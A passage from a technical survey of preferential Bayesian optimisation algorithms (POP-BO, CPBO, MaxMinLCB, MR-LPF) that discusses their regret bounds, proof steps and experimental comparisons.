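For a smooth kernel, the regret bound grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. This is because β grows like √T, as the margin β₁ does, and √(√T · T) is T^(3/4). If β grew only logarithmically, the bound would grow like √T. For a million duels, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. Kayal and colleagues write the full bound as (γ_T·T)^(3/4), up to logarithms. For a Matérn kernel in two dimensions, the theorem by Xu and colleagues requires a smoothness ν above 6, although experiments often use 1.5 or 2.5. The bound also hides a factor of at least κ, because the proof uses the sigmoid's worst slope everywhere.

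Xu and colleagues find the extra factor of about T^(1/4) reasonable because a comparison contains less information than a score. They report that regret in their simulations grew at nearly the rate this factor implies. But those runs lasted only a few dozen duels and used a margin designed to grow like √t. Kayal and colleagues later proved a bound of order √(γ_T·T), the same as for scores, so learning from comparisons does not require the extra factor.

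The Azuma–Hoeffding step is looser than necessary. For any fixed wrong function, the ratio of its likelihood to that of f has expected value one. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so a margin of log(1/δ) is enough for that function after any given number of duels. A margin for the whole class could then grow with log N instead of √(t·log N). The step from β₁ to β would also need a similar improvement for the regret bound to fall.

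### Reporting one answer

A user who wants one final setting can't simply take the last point, which may have been an experiment. With scores, the learner could report the point that scored highest, but duels give no such number. POP-BO instead looks back over the run for the round with the smallest value of

2(2M + √(β/λ))·σ(x, x'),

and reports that round's challenger. By step 3, this value is an upper bound on the challenger's shortfall, and the learner can compute it without knowing f or x*.

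The smallest bound cannot exceed the average over all rounds, so the reported point falls short of the best by at most order √(β·γ_T / T). For the linear and squared-exponential kernels, this is T^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many duels.

In practice, Xu and colleagues often reported the maximiser of the best-fitting function instead. This converged faster in their tests, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

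### How POP-BO performed

Xu and colleagues simulated all the judges with the Bradley–Terry model. They compared POP-BO with dueling Thompson sampling and two newer methods. One, *qEUBO*, shows the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. The other uses a skew Gaussian process and assumes past answers are noise-free.

On 30 functions drawn from a Gaussian process, POP-BO had the lowest total regret, and qEUBO had more than 2.5 times as much. POP-BO's official rule for reporting a final answer gave slightly worse results than qEUBO, but reporting the maximiser of the best fit instead gave faster convergence than qEUBO. POP-BO needed 9% of the computing time of dueling Thompson sampling. The skew-process method needed only 7%, but it got stuck on poor options because it gave noisy answers too much weight.

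The next test used seven standard functions, with 30 runs of 30 duels each. The table gives the average shortfall of the final answer, in units of each function's standard deviation:

| Function | Dueling Thompson sampling | qEUBO | Skew process | POP-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Branin | 1.35 | 0.71 | 2.20 | 0.31 |
| Bukin | 1.45 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Cross-in-Tray | 1.56 | 2.03 | 1.79 | 1.38 |
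| Eggholder | 3.08 | 3.11 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Holder Table | 3.21 | 3.20 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Levy13 | 2.36 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 0.35 |

POP-BO has the best average on six of the seven, but its lead on Eggholder is much smaller than the spread between runs, which is almost one unit.

In the thermal comfort test, the algorithms adjusted air temperature and air speed, and a standard formula called Predicted Mean Vote was used in place of a person. Over 30 simulations, qEUBO found a slightly better final setting but had almost twice POP-BO's total regret. The lower regret matters here because an occupant would have to experience every trial setting. On a six-dimensional test function, qEUBO had lower regret, but POP-BO found a slightly better final answer.

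These tests gave POP-BO information that a real user may not have. For the random functions, Xu and colleagues set the kernel's length scale to its true value and the norm bound to 1.1 times the true norm. For the standard functions, they chose the length scale using sampled data. When the norm bound is unknown, they suggest doubling it whenever the doubled bound allows a much better fit. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues object in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) that POP-BO needs direct evaluations of the utility to set several of its parameters, so it cannot run on preferences alone.

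### When reusing the previous option pays

Erarslan and colleagues also measured when reusing the previous option helps. They ran three versions of *EUBO*, a close relative of qEUBO, and counted the resources used to produce an option separately from those used to judge a pair. When judging used most of the resources, two new options per duel worked best, though reusing the last one was only slightly worse. When producing and judging used similar amounts, reuse was consistently best. When production used most of the resources, comparing each new option with five earlier ones was better.

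Their own algorithm, *CPBO*, reuses the previous option and lets the judge answer "no difference". It picks the new option whose comparison with the previous one should reveal the most about the maximum utility. In simulations where the judge couldn't distinguish between the options in 10% to 35% of random pairs, CPBO had the lowest average error on all seven test functions after 30 rounds. POP-BO, tested on four of them with the parameter settings from its own paper, did better than EUBO on one and worse on the other three. EUBO did best when the judge always had a preference.

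Three people then used CPBO to tune a machine that makes plant-based meat. Each new setting took 5 to 10 minutes to produce a sample, which they had to judge while it was warm, so they could compare it only with the previous sample. After 30 rounds, all three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none preferred any of the one to four alternatives they then tried by hand. The study didn't compare CPBO with another algorithm, so it shows that the method is practical but not that it is better than others.

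### Local search in high dimensions

With dozens of dimensions, a learner that searches the whole space can use most of its duels in poor regions. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) restrict the search to the neighbourhood of a good point. Their most robust method, *TuRPBO*, looks for challengers inside a box around the current winner. The box doubles in width after a run of successful challenges and halves after a run of failures. Another method, *PrefSQP*, compares the current point with d random neighbours in d dimensions, estimates the slope and curvature of the utility from the fitted model, and moves towards higher utility.

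Menn and colleagues tested functions with 8 to 96 dimensions. Local search did best when there were many dimensions and utility changed sharply over short distances. It helped less on very smooth functions, and from a bad starting point it could get trapped near a poor local peak.

They also tuned controllers for two simulated walking robots, starting from the best of several random controllers. On the larger problem, with 102 parameters, TuRPBO's best controller scored 275 on average and qEUBO's scored 122. The difference was greater when scores were summed over all trials in a run, with about 37,500 points for TuRPBO and about −7,000 for qEUBO. On the 33-parameter robot, the skew-process method, which searches globally, scored about 70,400 points and TuRPBO 91,800, a small gap given the variation between the ten runs. Without the good starting controller, the methods that follow the slope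 found worse controllers than random search did.

Menn and colleagues left POP-BO out of these tests because it needs direct evaluations, and they prove no regret bound for their own methods.

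## MaxMinLCB: choosing the pair as a Leader–Follower game

POP-BO chooses one option of each duel before the other, as do RUCB, which draws its champion at random, and CoLSTIM, which starts from an option with a high estimate. Pásztor and colleagues argue that such rules suit simple utilities in few dimensions but do not scale to harder problems. Their algorithm, *MaxMinLCB*, scores each option by how well it is sure to do against its most dangerous rival, then shows the option with the best score together with that rival. They describe this choice as a game between a Leader and a Follower.

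### Duels as logistic regression on pairs

If the second option in every duel were the same and had zero utility, the judge would prefer x with probability s(f(x)), and the learner could estimate f by ordinary kernel logistic regression. In real duels both options change, but the utility gap h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x') is a single function of the pair. The same regression can therefore estimate h, with a kernel that measures the similarity of two duels instead of two options.

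The dueling kernel k_D from the first section does this. Any kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), although the vectors may have infinitely many entries. The natural features of a duel are the difference φ(x) − φ(x'), as in MaxInP, and the inner product of two such differences expands to the four terms of k_D. For example, with room temperatures and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 2 degrees, k_D between the duel of 20 against 24 degrees and the duel of 21 against 25 is 1.40, while each duel has a value of 1.73 with itself. A result for one pair is therefore strong evidence about the other. Swapping the two options in one of the duels changes the value to −1.40, because a win for 20 degrees is a loss for 24.

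The function that best fits the answers is a weighted sum of kernel functions, in which each past duel adds a bump at one of its options and a dip of equal size at the other.

Pásztor and colleagues prove that h has the same norm as f if the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero over the domain, a condition that removes the unknown constant from f. Their statement that Matérn kernels meet this condition automatically on symmetric domains cannot be right, because a kernel that is positive everywhere has a leading eigenfunction that never changes sign, so it cannot average to zero. The error does not affect the confidence bound, which only requires that the norm of h not exceed the norm of f. This always holds, because the norm of h is the smallest norm of any utility with the same differences.

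### Bounds for every pair and every round

The learner estimates the chance that x beats x' as s(h_t(x, x')), where h_t is the difference between the two fitted utilities. Its uncertainty about the pair z = (x, x') is given by

σ_t(z)² = k_D(z, z) − kᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹k,

where k lists the values of k_D between z and each past duel, and K is the table of values among the past duels. The first term is the uncertainty before any duels, and the second is the part that past duels have removed. Pásztor and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

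|s(h_t(x, x')) − P(x beats x')| ≤ β_t·σ_t(x, x'), with β_t = B + ½·√(2κ(γ_t + log(1/δ)) / λ),

for all pairs and all rounds at once. Here γ_t is the information gain of the dueling kernel. Because the guarantee covers every round, the learner does not have to know the horizon, and the user can stop the run at any time.

The proof follows the one for MaxInP's ellipsoid, with the information gain in place of the number of features. A final step converts the error in utility into an error in probability, which is at most ¼ as large because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. POP-BO's confidence set is wider because its margin grows like √t even for the simplest kernels, whereas β_t grows only like √γ_t.

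Using the term λκ amounts to assuming that every past duel came from the flattest part of the sigmoid, where an answer gives the least information about the utility gap. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same kernel but weight each past duel by the sigmoid's slope at its estimated utility gap.

Like the other theoretical bounds, this one is very cautious. For two unrelated options with B = 1, λ = 1 and a 5% error level, the norm bound alone limits each option's chance of winning to between 0.20 and 0.80. After 700 duels between them, the interval around the estimate still extends by 0.5 in each direction. Pásztor and colleagues tuned B, λ and the kernel settings separately for each algorithm in their experiments. One of the λ values they tried was zero, which makes β infinite in the formula.

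They also tested whether the logistic loss, which matches the way the answers arise, is worth using on the simpler problem with a fixed second option. Every method showed the option with the highest upper bound. Over 2,000 rounds, the logistic version had lower regret than GP-UCB, which fits the probabilities by least squares, on four of seven test functions. On Ackley, its regret was 24 and GP-UCB's was 96. GP-UCB did better on Branin (45 against 75) and Michalewicz (175 against 284), and slightly better on Eggholder.

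### One round of the game

Each round of MaxMinLCB has four steps.

1. The learner computes LCB(x beats x') = s(h_t(x, x')) − β_t·σ_t(x, x') for every pair, and the matching upper bounds. It keeps the plausible maximisers.
2. For each plausible option x, the Follower picks the plausible rival x' with the lowest LCB(x beats x'). This lowest value is the *guaranteed value* of x.
3. The Leader picks the option with the highest guaranteed value.
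4. The learner shows the Leader's option and the Follower's reply to it, then updates its estimates.

Take three options again, this time with closely matched estimates. The learner estimates that A beats B with probability 0.52 ± 0.10, that A beats C with probability 0.55 ± 0.22, and that B beats C with probability 0.53 ± 0.16. All three options are plausible, since the lowest of the upper bounds is 0.58, for B against A. The lower bounds are:

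| Leader's option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The Leader picks B, and the Follower replies with C. A has the best estimates, but the learner knows so little about how A fares against C that A might lose two of every three duels between them.

A greedy rule would instead make A the champion and pair it with C, whose upper bound against A (0.67) is higher than B's (0.58). MaxInP would also compare A with C, because that pair has the widest interval.

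Suppose further duels between B and C narrow that pair's interval to ± 0.10 without changing the three estimates. These duels also provide evidence about the other pairs, so the intervals shrink to ± 0.095 for A against B and ± 0.155 for A against C. The guaranteed values are now 0.395 for A, 0.385 for B and 0.295 for C, so the Leader switches to A and the Follower again replies with C.

### What kind of game it is

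The upper bound on the probability that C beats B is one minus the lower bound on the probability that B beats C. The rival against which B has the lowest LCB is therefore also the rival with the highest UCB against B. So the Follower is RUCB's challenger, and only the choice of Leader is new.

The Leader is pessimistic, which would be a mistake in an ordinary bandit problem, because a learner that always chose the option with the highest lower bound could settle on a well-tested option and never try a better one. In a duel, the Follower explores, because an option with little data has a high upper bound and so soon appears as the Follower's reply.

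The guaranteed value also limits regret. If the bounds hold, the best option, whichever it is, beats B at most 63% of the time, A at most 67% and C at most 77%. The Leader therefore picks B, which has the smallest worst-case shortfall.

This protection covers only one of the two options, so the pair can still be a poor choice. If the estimates in the example are right, the game's pair, B against C, has a regret of 0.035, while A against C has 0.025. The largest regret that the intervals allow is also higher for the game's pair, at 0.195 compared with 0.135. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate their rule with a different set of three options, where the game picks the pair with the least regret and the optimistic and most-uncertain rules pick worse ones. Whether the game picks the best pair therefore depends on the problem.

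In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits first and the other responds. If the learner knew the utilities, the order of moves would not matter. In the first section's example, where A beats B with probability 0.622 and C with probability 0.881, A is the worst opponent for every option. The Leader's best choice is therefore A, which guarantees a value of one half, and the Follower can do no better than reply with A. The Follower would also choose A if it moved first.

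The order of moves matters when the game uses lower bounds. No plausible option has a lower bound above one half against another plausible option, because the second would then have an upper bound below one half and would not be plausible. If the Follower chose first, the Leader could do no better than copy that choice and secure exactly one half. The learner would then compare an option with itself in every round and learn nothing.

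If the players in the second example moved at the same time, each would have to randomise, and at equilibrium they would still choose the same option in about 36% of rounds. Letting the Follower see the Leader's choice avoids these wasted rounds.

How much the nesting matters also depends on how the learner measures uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applies MaxMinLCB to answers from language models, but gives each answer its own interval instead of each pair. The lower bound on x beating x' is then s(lower bound of x − upper bound of x'). Whatever the Leader picks, the Follower's best reply is the answer with the highest upper bound, or the runner-up if the Leader has taken that answer. Most of the interaction between the players therefore disappears. The interaction matters only when the learner may know two options well relative to each other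 but poorly relative to a third.

The Leader and Follower are both calculations inside one learner. The judge is not a player, and nobody is trying to make the learner lose. The judge's answers reflect an underlying utility, so the best option can be defined without a game, whereas the von Neumann winner, used when preferences are cyclic, is defined as a solution to one. MaxMinLCB uses the Leader and Follower only to select a pair, but in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) they are two policies.

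### How the proof removes the best option

Let x be the Leader's option, x' the Follower's reply, and ω = β_t·σ_t(x, x'), so the confidence interval for this pair has width 2ω. Assume all the confidence bounds hold, which keeps the best option x* in the plausible set.

1. The best option's margin over x is P(x* beats x) − ½. This equals ½ − P(x beats x*), which is at most ½ − LCB(x beats x*).
2. The Follower could have replied with x* but chose the rival with the lowest LCB. Hence ½ − LCB(x beats x*) is at most ½ − LCB(x beats x').
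3. Because x is plausible, its upper bound against x' is at least one half. The lower bound is 2ω below the upper bound, so ½ − LCB(x beats x') is at most 2ω.
4. The Follower's option x' may be worse than x. The interval for the pair limits P(x beats x') to at most ½ + 2ω, so the utility gap f(x) − f(x') is at most 2κω. Converting this gap back into a probability and combining it with step 3 gives a dueling regret of at most (2 + κ/2)·ω for the round.
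5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties σ_t over T rounds add up to at most order √(T·γ_T), if κ and λ stay fixed.

Step 2 removes x* from the bound, by the same argument as in RUCB, CoLSTIM and POP-BO.

In the NeurIPS version, Pásztor and colleagues tried to show that the learner is never more uncertain about x against x* than about x against x'. One of the inequalities in that argument points the wrong way, and the claim is false in general, because the rival with the lowest LCB need not have the widest interval. The newer version replaces the argument with steps 1 to 3.

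The total regret is of order β_T·√(T·γ_T). Since β_T grows like √γ_T, this is of order

γ_T·√T.

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, this is the T^0.79 of the first section, while POP-BO's bound grows like T^0.96. The bound for MaxMinLCB is better than trivial only if ν is greater than half the number of dimensions. (MR-LPF later achieves √(γ_T·T).)

The curvature constant κ enters the bound three times, through β, σ and step 4, so the bound grows like κ²·γ_T·√T when κ is large. Utilities in the experiments range from −3 to 3, so κ is about 405. The bound is then far above 1,000, which is more than any algorithm could lose in 2,000 duels.

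A shorter version of step 4 avoids one factor of κ. For positive gaps, the curve s(a) − ½ starts at zero and flattens, so the margin for the sum of two gaps is at most the sum of their margins. Let g be ½ − LCB(x beats x'). By steps 1 and 2, the best option's margin over x is at most g. The margin of x over x' is at most 2ω − g, because the upper bound lies that far above ½. The best option's margin over x' is therefore at most 2ω, and the regret of the round is at most (g + 2ω)/2, which is at most 2ω because g is at most 2ω. Total regret then grows like κ·γ_T·√T.

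### What the Leader adds

Pásztor and colleagues' proof does not use the Leader's maximisation. Steps 1 to 5 need only a plausible x and the Follower's reply to it. The theorem would hold with the same constants if the learner drew x at random from the plausible set, as RUCB does, or took the option with the highest estimated utility, which is always plausible.

Pásztor and colleagues also prove bounds of order γ_T·√T for kernel versions of MaxInP and information-directed sampling, using the same confidence intervals. Their stated bound for MaxInP is smaller than the one for MaxMinLCB by a factor of 2 + κ/2, which is about 200 for the utilities in their experiments. The rate therefore comes from the confidence intervals and is no reason to prefer the Leader–Follower game.

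The shorter version of step 4 bounds the regret per round by 2ω, the same bound as for MaxInP. The Leader plays a small role here by making g as small as possible, which for a given ω can lower the bound from 2ω to ω. But a different Leader would face a different reply with a different ω, so this does not prove that the total regret is lower, and support for the Leader has to come from experiments.

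### The cost of the search

To find the Leader's option, the learner must work out the Follower's reply to every candidate. With 100 options, this means checking 10,000 ordered pairs, which is easy. Ten grid points along each of six dimensions give a million options and 10¹² pairs. A rule that fixes one option before choosing the other needs only about two million evaluations in the same space, because it goes through the million options once for each of the two choices.

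On a continuous space, a solver searching over x must run another search over x' at each step. Pásztor and colleagues note that such sequential problems are NP-hard even for linear functions, although approximate methods exist. The guaranteed value also has kinks where the Follower switches from one reply to another, which makes gradient-based optimisation harder. If the inner search misses the strongest reply, the guaranteed value is too high, and the Leader may pick an option only because of that error.

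Pásztor and colleagues avoided these difficulties in their experiments by checking every pair on a grid. Each of the 11 configurations in their comparison of selection rules took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. They have not tested the algorithm with an approximate solver.

The guarantee holds even if the search for the Leader's option is rough, because the proof works for any plausible option. The search for the Follower's reply has to be accurate, because step 2 relies on it. A learner could therefore compare guaranteed values for a modest sample of plausible options, choose the option with the highest value, and use the rest of its computing time to find the Follower's reply.

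### Can the learner drop the plausible set?

Restricting both players to plausible options is another difficulty in a continuous space, where checking one option means comparing it with infinitely many others. Pásztor and colleagues conjecture that MaxMinLCB would have a similar guarantee without this restriction, which they omitted in their experiments.

The conjecture is true if the learner keeps a single confidence set of utility functions and takes each LCB and UCB as the lowest and highest win probability that any function in the set allows. If x is not plausible, some option z has a higher utility than x under every function in the set. The Leader then prefers z to x because z has a higher LCB against any opponent. The Follower also prefers z because replying with z gives the Leader a lower LCB than replying with x, whatever the Leader has chosen. Neither player would ever choose x,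 so the restriction does not change which pair is chosen.

This argument does not quite cover the intervals that Pásztor and colleagues use. They extend each interval by β·σ on either side of an estimated probability, wherever it lies on the sigmoid, so the intervals for different pairs need not correspond to any single set of utilities. The argument would cover intervals built around the utility gap and then converted into probabilities.

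### How MaxMinLCB performed

Pásztor and colleagues compared six selection rules on seven standard test functions, each with 100 grid points and a simulated Bradley–Terry judge. All six rules used the same kind of confidence intervals, so differences in their results come from how they choose pairs. With these shared intervals, POP-BO and MultiSBM become the same algorithm, because both keep one option from the previous duel and pair it with the most optimistic challenger.

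An eighth test used restaurant reviews from Yelp. The options were 275 restaurants in Philadelphia, each described by 32 numbers that a language model computed from its reviews. The learner looked for the favourite restaurant of each of 20 users, with their star ratings as utilities. The data contained 2,563 reviews for 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant, so Pásztor and colleagues estimated more than half of the ratings from those of similar users.

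The table gives the average dueling regret after 2,000 duels over 20 random seeds, with standard errors. IDS stands for information-directed sampling.

| Test | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | IDS | RUCB | Doubler | MaxInP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 163 ± 22 | 101 ± 14 | 114 ± 9 | 340 ± 2 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 128 ± 5 | 106 ± 6 | 136 ± 4 | 136 ± 6 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 58 ± 13 | 58 ± 7 | 44 ± 12 | 109 ± 2 |
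| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 111 ± 9 | 84 ± 0.7 | 72 ± 2 | 120 ± 1 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 141 ± 12 | 213 ± 40 | 154 ± 4 | 230 ± 34 |
| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 132 ± 15 | 200 ± 28 | 154 ± 3 | 204 ± 20 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 188 ± 21 | 269 ± 46 | 183 ± 11 | 260 ± 40 |
| Yelp | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 255 ± 22 | 214 ± 22 | 263 ± 28 | 409 ± 15 |

MaxMinLCB had the lowest average regret on four of the eight tests: Ackley, Eggholder, Michalewicz and Yelp. MultiSBM did better than MaxMinLCB on Branin, Matyas, Rosenbrock and Hölder, though information-directed sampling had the lowest average on Hölder. RUCB tied with MultiSBM for the lowest on Matyas and was slightly below MaxMinLCB on Branin. Pásztor and colleagues' claim that their algorithm consistently outperforms the others is therefore too strong. They also credit information-directed sampling with the lowest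 regret on Matyas, but its regret there was 128, well above the 106 of MultiSBM and RUCB.

MaxMinLCB was clearly better than MultiSBM on Ackley and Eggholder, by three to four standard errors of the difference, and worse on Matyas by about two. The differences on the other five tests were within the noise. The eight averages sum to 879 for MaxMinLCB and 909 for MultiSBM, a difference of 3%.

The pattern fits the claim that choosing the pair jointly helps on harder problems. Branin, Matyas and Rosenbrock are fairly smooth, while Ackley and Eggholder have many local peaks and steep slopes. MultiSBM always compares the next challenger with the last one. This is often sensible on a smooth function, but on a rugged one the last challenger may have been an exploratory choice that turned out badly.

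The comparison with RUCB most directly isolates the effect of the Leader's choice. RUCB chooses its challenger by the Follower's rule, but it draws its first option at random from the plausible set, because Pásztor and colleagues ran it without the favourite. MaxMinLCB had lower regret than RUCB on six of the eight tests, and roughly half as much on Rosenbrock, Eggholder and Michalewicz. The theorem does not distinguish between the two ways of choosing the first option, but a careful choice evidently matters in runs of this length.

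MaxInP, by contrast, has the smallest stated bound of the three rules that Pásztor and colleagues analyse, yet its regret was the highest or joint highest on every test except Michalewicz, where only RUCB did worse. On Ackley, MaxInP and RUCB kept exploring longer, while MaxMinLCB, Doubler and information-directed sampling were the first to show good options.

The table omits an obvious competitor, which shows the option with the highest estimated utility (the greedy option) and pairs it with the Follower's reply, much as CoLSTIM does for linear utilities. This rule has the same guarantee as MaxMinLCB and needs no nested search. Information-directed sampling is the closest algorithm in the table, since it also starts from the greedy option, but it chooses the opponent by a different criterion and sometimes pairs the greedy option with itself. Without a comparison to the missing rule, it is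 unclear how much of MaxMinLCB's advantage over RUCB comes from the Leader's pessimism and how much would come from any sensible first choice.

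## MR-LPF: exploring in rounds and discarding losers

MaxMinLCB's regret bound of γ_T·√T gives no guarantee for rough utilities in many dimensions. Kayal and colleagues reduce the bound to √(γ_T·T), the best known order even for noisy scores, with an algorithm called *Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (MR-LPF). Like MaxInP, it compares the two surviving options whose utility gap is most uncertain. But it waits until the end of a round to use that round's answers, instead of updating after each one as MaxInP does.

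### One round of MR-LPF

The learner has to know the horizon T in advance. The first round has √T duels, and each later round has √(N·T), where N is the number of duels in the previous round. A run of 10,000 duels therefore has rounds of 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 duels, plus a short last round of 112. A run of a million duels also takes only five rounds.

Each round has four steps.

1. The learner starts an empty record. The survivors are all the options in round 1, and later those that passed the previous round's test.
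2. It repeatedly shows the two survivors with the largest uncertainty σ(x, x'). Since σ depends only on which pairs the learner has shown, it could write out the whole list before the first duel.
3. At the end of the round, it fits the utility to that round's answers alone.
4. It drops every option whose upper bound on beating some other survivor is below one half.

Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.5 and −1, the kernel treats them as unrelated, and T = 10,000. In round 1 the learner shows each pair 33 or 34 times, regardless of the answers. With λ = 0.05 and β = 1, the settings in Kayal and colleagues' synthetic tests, the allowance for error after this round is 0.10. If the learner estimates that C has a 0.15 chance of beating A and B has a 0.42 chance, their upper bounds are 0.25 and 0.52. The learner discards C because its bound is below 0.5, and keeps B. All 1,000 duels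 of round 2 are therefore between A and B. They shrink the allowance to about 0.02, B drops out, and the learner shows A against itself for the remaining 8,900 duels.

The total regret is about 78, of which 61 comes from round 2. A learner that checked its bounds after every duel could have dropped B much sooner, but waiting until the end of the round allows MR-LPF to use narrower confidence intervals. MR-LPF also suits projects with many judges, who can answer all the duels of a round at once.

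### Why the answers have to wait

The error in an estimated utility gap is roughly a weighted sum of noise terms, one for each duel, plus a small bias from the penalty. If the learner fixes the pairs before seeing any answers, the noise terms are independent and mostly cancel. Kayal and colleagues conclude that, for any one pair, the estimated win probability is within β·σ of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, where

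β = ¼·[B + √(κ·log(2/δ) / (2λ))].

Unlike MaxMinLCB's β, this one does not contain the information gain.

MaxMinLCB cannot use the formula because its choice of pairs depends on earlier answers. An option that loses its first few duels by bad luck may not appear again, so nothing corrects its low estimate. The proof therefore has to control the noise in every direction at once, which loosens the bound by a factor of √γ_T. MR-LPF only needs the bound for a finite list of pairs at the end of each round, so the logarithm of the number of options, |X|, replaces γ_T. (Saha's Sta'D avoids a factor of √d for linear utilities in the same way.) For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in three dimensions, γ_T is of order 180 at a million duels, while the logarithm for 1,000 options and a 5% error level is about 12.

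The published proof is incomplete at this step because it treats the weights on the noise terms as fixed. In least-squares regression, these weights depend only on the pairs. With the logistic loss, they also depend on the slope of the sigmoid between the true and the fitted gap, and therefore on the answers. This dependence weakens as the fit improves. A rough calculation suggests that it is negligible if γ_N is well below √N for a round of N duels, which holds for a Matérn kernel in fewer than 2ν dimensions. In higher dimensions, it is unclear whether the narrower intervals are valid.

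### How elimination makes the duels closer

If two options both survive a round, the upper bound on each one's probability of beating the other is at least one half, so the true win probability is within 2β·σ of one half. Once round 1 is long enough, every surviving pair has a win probability p between ¼ and ¾. The inverse slope of the sigmoid, 1/(p(1 − p)), is then at most 16/3, so Kayal and colleagues replace κ by 6 in all their formulas from round 2 onwards. With utilities between −5 and 5, κ would otherwise be about 22,000.

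The original κ still affects the guarantee in two places. The bound holds only for horizons above a threshold T₀, chosen so that round 1 is long enough to bring the win probabilities between ¼ and ¾. T₀ depends on κ but not on T, and it can be huge. With utility gaps of at most 3 (so κ is about 22), λ = 0.05, 100 options and a 5% error level, T₀ is over 100 billion duels.

Round 2 also depends on κ, because its survivors were selected using the wide intervals of round 1. Kayal and colleagues' final formula applies the narrower intervals to every round, but their calculation for round 2 gives a term of roughly κ·√(T·γ), where γ is evaluated at √T duels instead of T. For Matérn kernels, this term grows more slowly than √(γ_T·T), so κ drops out of the leading term, but slowly. With ν = 2.5 in three dimensions, the κ term shrinks relative to √(γ_T·T) by a factor of less than four over the first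 million duels. For linear and squared-exponential kernels, the two terms grow at the same rate, up to constants, so κ remains.

### The regret bound and its conditions

Suppose that all the confidence intervals hold.

1. *All remaining uncertainties are small.* The learner always showed the widest pair, and widths never grow during a round. At the end of a round of N duels, no surviving pair is therefore wider than any pair shown in that round. The squared widths of the pairs shown add up to at most a constant times γ_N, so every remaining width is at most of order √(γ_N/N).
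2. *Every survivor is nearly as good as the best option.* As in MaxInP's proof, the best option x* always survives, and it beats any other survivor x with probability at most ½ + 2β·σ(x, x*).
3. *Every later round has the same bound.* The next round has √(N·T) duels, and the regret of each is at most of order β·√(γ_N/N). The product is at most β·√(γ_T·T), whatever N is.

The third step explains the choice of round lengths. A longer round would show the same survivors too often before the next test, and shorter rounds would add up to more of them. Round 1 adds at most ½√T, because no duel has a regret above one half. The number of rounds grows only like log log T, so the total regret is of order

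√(γ_T · T · log(|X|/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors in T.

The bound contains log|X|, so the theorem covers only finite sets of options. The learner can replace a continuous space with a fine grid, and the logarithm stays small, at about 14 for a million points. A large grid makes the computation harder, though, because the search for the widest pair covers all pairs of survivors. If the user doesn't know the horizon, the learner can guess one and restart with double the guess each time it reaches the end, which multiplies the bound by a constant.

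### How many duels a good answer takes

A user who wants one final answer can take any option that survives the last round. Its shortfall, the amount by which the best option's chance of beating it exceeds one half, is at most of order √(γ_T/T), ignoring logarithms. Setting this equal to a target ε and solving for T gives the number of duels needed:

| Kernel | Duels needed for a shortfall of ε, up to logarithms |
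|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d / ε² |
| Squared exponential | 1 / ε² |
| Matérn | 1 / ε^(2 + d/ν) |

Under MR-LPF's guarantee, halving the error with the squared-exponential kernel takes four times as many duels, compared with 16 times under POP-BO's. With a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in three dimensions, MR-LPF needs about nine times as many.

These rates match the best ones for noisy scores. In *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) prove a limit for any algorithm that observes scores with Gaussian noise. They construct functions that are almost flat except for one narrow bump of height 2ε. The bound on the function's norm limits how narrow the bump can be, and a shorter bump can be narrower. For a Matérn kernel, the bump could therefore be in about 1/ε^(d/ν) places. Detecting it takes about 1/ε² scores in each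 place, so finding it takes about 1/ε^(2 + d/ν) scores in total. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) gives the corresponding limits on total regret, both for the average and for guarantees that, like MR-LPF's, hold with a fixed probability.

A yes-or-no answer can be nearly as useful as a score. When two options are equally good, one answer gives as much information about a small change in the gap between them as measuring the gap directly with noise of variance 4. For very unequal options, the equivalent variance rises to κ. An algorithm that quickly moves to comparing nearly equal options therefore loses only a constant factor by using answers instead of scores.

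Kayal and colleagues describe their match with the lower bound as informal. As in Saha's lower bound for linear utilities, a learner can simulate one duel with two noisy scores, so it needs at least half as many duels as scores. But the simulated answers follow the Bradley–Terry model only if the scores have Gumbel noise, and Scarlett and colleagues assume Gaussian noise. The difference probably affects only constants, because the lower-bound argument depends on how hard it is to detect a small shift in noisy scores. A shift of ε in standard Gumbel noise is about as hard to detect as one in Gaussian noise of variance one.

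### The three kernel bounds compared

For a Matérn kernel, γ_T grows like T^g with g = d/(2ν + d), up to logarithms. With ν = 2.5 and d = 3, g is 3/8. Substituting this into the three regret bounds gives:

- POP-BO: (γ_T·T)^(3/4) has exponent ¾·(1 + g) = 1.03.
- MaxMinLCB: γ_T·√T has exponent ½ + g = 0.875.
- MR-LPF: √(γ_T·T) has exponent ½·(1 + g) = 0.69.

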